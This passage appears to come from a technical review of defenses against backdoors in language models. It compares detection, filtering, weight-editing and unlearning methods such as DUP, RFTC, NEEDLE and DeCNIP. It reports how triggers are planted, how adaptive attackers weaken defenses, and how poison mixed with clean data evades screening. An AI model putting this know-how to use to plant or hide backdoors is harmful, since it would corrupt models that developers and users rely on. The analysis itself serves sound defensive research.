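The repair results all come from SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews labeled positive or negative. The attacker wants the model to call negative reviews positive. Hu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data with four attacks. BadNets inserts a rare word such as "cf", AddSent adds a fixed sentence, Stylebkd rewrites the review in the style of the Bible, and Synbkd gives it a particular sentence structure. Without a defense, the ASR was between 82% and 100%. Each cell gives the detector's recall, then the ASR after repair:

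| Attack | BERT | BART | LLaMA 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% / 1.6% | 99.8% / 3.8% | 67.9% / 1.4% | 99.6% / 0.2% |
| AddSent | 100.0% / 0.2% | 97.0% / 2.2% | 98.9% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |
| Stylebkd | 67.9% / 5.8% | 99.5% / 3.2% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 99.8% / 0.0% |
| Synbkd | 56.0% / 5.5% | 90.2% / 1.2% | 75.9% / 0.7% | 87.0% / 0.0% |

(The paper's appendix defines its two error rates the wrong way round. The 5% threshold and the size of the test set both support the reading used here.)

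The repair worked even where the detector missed a third or more of the triggered texts, as some corrective unlearning methods did with images. However, the algorithm as printed takes both the flagged and the presumed clean texts from the test inputs. If Hu and colleagues ran it that way, the missed texts were in the clean set with their correct labels, and training on them would have helped remove the backdoor. The ASR would also be weak evidence of how the repaired model handles triggered texts it had not seen.

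The ASRs are also suspiciously low for a task with two labels. A model with 91% accuracy should misclassify about 9% of negative reviews as positive, with or without a trigger. After DUP, the average ASR was 1.6%, and on Qwen it was zero under three attacks. The repaired model may have learned to associate the trigger with "negative", or it may favor "negative" in general. The loss encourages the trigger association, because the student differs most from a teacher that answers "positive" by being certain of "negative". An attacker might then be able to use the old trigger to make the model label positive reviews as negative. Adding the trigger to positive reviews would test this.

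This kind of loss could do more damage when answers are open-ended. SST-2 has only two labels, so the opposite of the attacker's answer is the correct one. A chat model can differ from a backdoored answer in many ways, including by writing nonsense.

Clean accuracy fell by at most about two points on BERT and BART and about four on LLaMA. On Qwen, it fell by 8 points under Stylebkd and by 12 under AddSent, from 95.7% to 83.5%. The detector is unlikely to have caused the larger drop, since it caught every triggered text and wrongly flagged 6.5% of clean ones, about the usual share. The cause was probably the unlearning step or its settings.

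### Does DUP's detector matter?

Hu and colleagues tested their loss on BERT with each of its two terms removed in turn. Removing the clean-text term cut the ASR to zero but made the model unusable. Without the unlearning term, accuracy stayed high but the backdoor was almost unaffected. This second result agrees with the D-BR experiments on images, where relearning alone did little to remove the backdoor.

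The second result comes closest to testing repair alone. It shows that this method needs some flagged texts, but not how accurate the flags must be. Hu and colleagues compared their detector with three others, but they report no run that used the other detectors' flagged texts in the same unlearning step. They also didn't try perfect or random flags. The best rival, NAS, missed 53% of triggered texts on SST-2, while DUP's detector missed 10%. DUP's repair worked on BERT when the detector missed 44% of triggered texts, so it might have worked with NAS too.

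DUP was also tested against an attacker who knows about the defense, controls the training and adds a penalty that makes poisoned texts look like clean ones in every layer. On BERT, the attack success rate after DUP rose from 5.8% to 12.3% for Stylebkd, from 5.5% to 8.4% for Synbkd and from 1.6% to 3.5% for BadNets, and fell from 0.2% to zero for AddSent. The 12.3% for Stylebkd is only slightly above the rate of ordinary mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor survived. There are no detection results for this test, so it doesn't show which stage the attacker weakened.

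An attacker who poisons a fifth of the data is also unusually careless, and smaller amounts of poison may be harder for the detector to find. Hu and colleagues tested the detector on two more datasets, Yelp reviews and news topics, but both are also classification tasks.

### Filtering before fine-tuning: RFTC

In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filter the data before training. Their method, RFTC, examines the responses instead of the prompts and relies on the attacker wanting a particular output. In their examples, poisoned translations end with "Get out of my way!", whatever the source text was about.

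For each prompt, a small reference model writes a response. The defender splits the dataset's response into sentences and counts how many of each sentence's two-word sequences also appear in the reference response. If any sentence has too few matches, the defender flags the sample. This catches nearly all the poisoned samples but also flags around 15% of the clean ones, because a good translation can use different words from the reference.

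The defender then represents each suspicious response by the words it contains, with more weight on words that are rare elsewhere, and sorts the responses into clusters. Poisoned responses share a sentence, so they lie close together. The defender returns the most spread-out cluster to the dataset and discards the rest.

In the main tests, on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, RFTC caught between 95.9% and 99.8% of the poisoned samples and flagged no clean ones. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the remaining data had an ASR of 0% in every case, compared with 80% to 99% without the filter. A repair stage would have had no backdoor to remove and almost no lost accuracy to recover.

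Removing only the trigger worked much worse. One rival defense, which translates every prompt into another language and back, destroyed at least 98% of the triggers that combine two interjections, such as "well" and "oh", but the ASR was still between 58% and 97%. The malicious sentence stayed in the responses, so the model could probably learn to connect it with whatever the rewritten prompts had in common.

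RFTC's recall dropped to 65.4% with a rare-word trigger in 1% of 10,000 samples, which would leave about 35 poisoned samples in the data. RFTC also wrongly removed 9.4% of an unpoisoned question-answering dataset. Open-ended answers are the larger problem because, as Jinwen Chen and colleagues acknowledge, they are hard to compare with a reference. If an attack produces a different harmful answer each time, the poisoned samples also might not form a tight cluster.

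### Repair when the trigger is known: NEEDLE

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method applied after the trigger has been identified. It edits the model's weights directly, without the training data or further training.

The defender runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and averages its internal activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some cleanup, gives a direction *b* that represents the backdoor. Deleting *b* outright is risky because *b* overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, deleting it raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points.

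NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix *R*, and keeps only the part of *b* that lies outside them:

*u* = ( *I* − *RR*ᵀ ) *b*

*W*_new = *W* − *u* ( *b*ᵀ*W* ) / ‖*u*‖²

where *W* is a weight matrix that writes to the model's internal state. After this edit, *b*ᵀ*W*_new = 0, so the layer can no longer write along the backdoor direction. *R*ᵀ*W*_new equals *R*ᵀ*W*, so its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. The defender edits layers 12 to 34 in order, with a small correction after each one for the drift caused by earlier edits. In the same test, this limited the rise in harmful responses to 5.8 points.

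Kim and colleagues tested three backdoors, which make the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into code. They used two triggers for each. These are the average ASRs:

| Defense | Knows the trigger | Gemma 4B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
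| OSFT | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW, which trains neighboring layers to behave consistently, did nearly as well on Gemma but reduced the model's scores on general tasks by 15%, compared with less than 1% for NEEDLE.

OSFT, the fairest comparison for NEEDLE, fine-tunes the model on ordinary prompts that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers. Its average ASR combines very different results, at most 1% for insults and refusals but 84% to 92% for code. For the code attack, Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE coding prompts but trained OSFT on general instructions, so OSFT might have done much better with coding examples. NEEDLE had more trouble with the refusal backdoor, where its ASR reached 15.5% on Qwen, because the behavior it should remove is so similar to the one it should preserve.

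A detector such as RFTC could help find the trigger that NEEDLE needs, since a person who reads the flagged samples may well recognize it. But anyone who has those samples can usually filter them out and fine-tune again, so NEEDLE is more useful to a defender without the training data.

### Repair when the defender searches for the trigger: DeCNIP

DeCNIP, a method by Yuxi Li and colleagues, searches for the trigger and then repairs the model. It is a chain in a looser sense, because the first stage produces triggers instead of a list of poisoned samples. The backdoors in their tests make a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

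The search starts from the string "!!!" and changes it piece by piece. At each step, it keeps the change that brings the model's output on harmful requests closest to its output on harmless ones. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish and look nothing like the real triggers, yet they work almost as well. The defender then compares each neuron's average activity with and without these strings and shrinks the weights of those that change sharply, about 0.1% of all neurons.

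Across five models and four attacks, DeCNIP cut the average ASR of the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. The next best method on average, fine-tuning on safety examples, left the ASR at 22.6%. On three of the five models, however, that simple method got the ASR down to about 1% to 3%, so the search is not always worth the extra effort. DeCNIP also reduced the ASR from 56.5% to 7.3% on a 70-billion-parameter model.

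The search kept a string only if its success rate exceeded 90% of the original trigger's, a threshold that a real defender couldn't calculate without knowing the trigger. The technique also resembles one that attackers use to find strings that break the safeguards of ordinary models. Some of the strings may therefore be unrelated to the backdoor, and DeCNIP may work partly by making the model refuse more readily. Running the same search on an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned would help separate the two effects.

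### Can unlearning one backdoor remove another?

A defender who finds one trigger can't be sure it is the only one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) planted eight backdoors in the same model and removed one at a time. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

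To remove a backdoor, they briefly trained the model on ordinary web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples (about 200) and continuing with the original text after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same training without triggers left all the backdoors in place, so the effect was not ordinary forgetting.

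Removing other types of backdoor had little effect on the two that use fixed sentences. This is a problem for a defender who relies on the removal of one backdoor to weaken others, though RFTC detects fixed sentences best.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how much each removal changes the activity of each part of the model. The more closely the changes from removing one backdoor resemble those needed to remove another, the lower the second backdoor's ASR. The correlation averaged 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. A defender can't use this measure to check for unknown backdoors, because calculating it requires text that contains the trigger.

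One proposal is for developers to plant backdoors on purpose and then remove them, hoping to also remove an attacker's. This would require no detection. Gaperon's developers had planted two language-switching backdoors in the models during pretraining, and removing a lower-case backdoor added later weakened the older ones.

But every test except one used only three-word triggers, so the models may just have learned to ignore odd three-word sequences. In the exception, one trigger was ten owl emojis, and removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though those two might have affected each other only weakly whatever form their triggers took. For now, the method is a promising extra precaution, but a defender shouldn't count on it to remove a trigger nobody has found.

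### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can activate poison that does nothing by itself. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. They then fine-tuned another copy on the same lists mixed with 100,000 that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. This copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no effect.

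The same thing happened in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labeled as 7. The patch made the model call other digits 7 in 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

Their explanation is that the poisoned data alone does not reveal whether the strange behavior belongs to the task or to the trigger. The task is the more prominent feature, so the model mostly connects the behavior with that. Clean examples of the same task rule this out and leave only the trigger. A simple regression model gives the share of the behavior that appears in a chat with the trigger:

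L = 1 / [ 1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/( *a* + *q n*_c ) ]

Here *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* act like extra examples that contain only the task or only the trigger, without the behavior. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 76%.

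This is a problem for anyone who screens data in parts. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, and RFTC would have no malicious sentence to look for. A filter that misses some poisoned samples could also leave a harmful mixture of poisoned and clean data. Qwen3-8B learned the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, and a filter with 95% recall would leave that many if there were 10,000 poisoned lists to begin with. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

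Clarke and colleagues mixed the poisoned and clean data in one run, whereas a repair stage trains on clean data afterward, so their results apply less directly to repair by further training. Still, the same reasoning suggests that clean examples without the trigger can teach a model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. Clarke and colleagues cite a related study in which further training on harmless data stopped misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but not to prompts that resembled the original training data. A defender who tested only ordinary prompts would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

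Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed backdoors even though the data never contained the trigger. This attack had to meet a stricter standard of success than the attacks in earlier work where backdoors survived safety training, so it may have been easier to disrupt.

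Training on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers, is safer. In the regression model, such examples increase *c*, and adding 5,000 of them reduces the 76% to about 42%. OSFT and Bouger and colleagues' removal step both use such examples, which, like relabeled images, can be made from the samples a detector flags.
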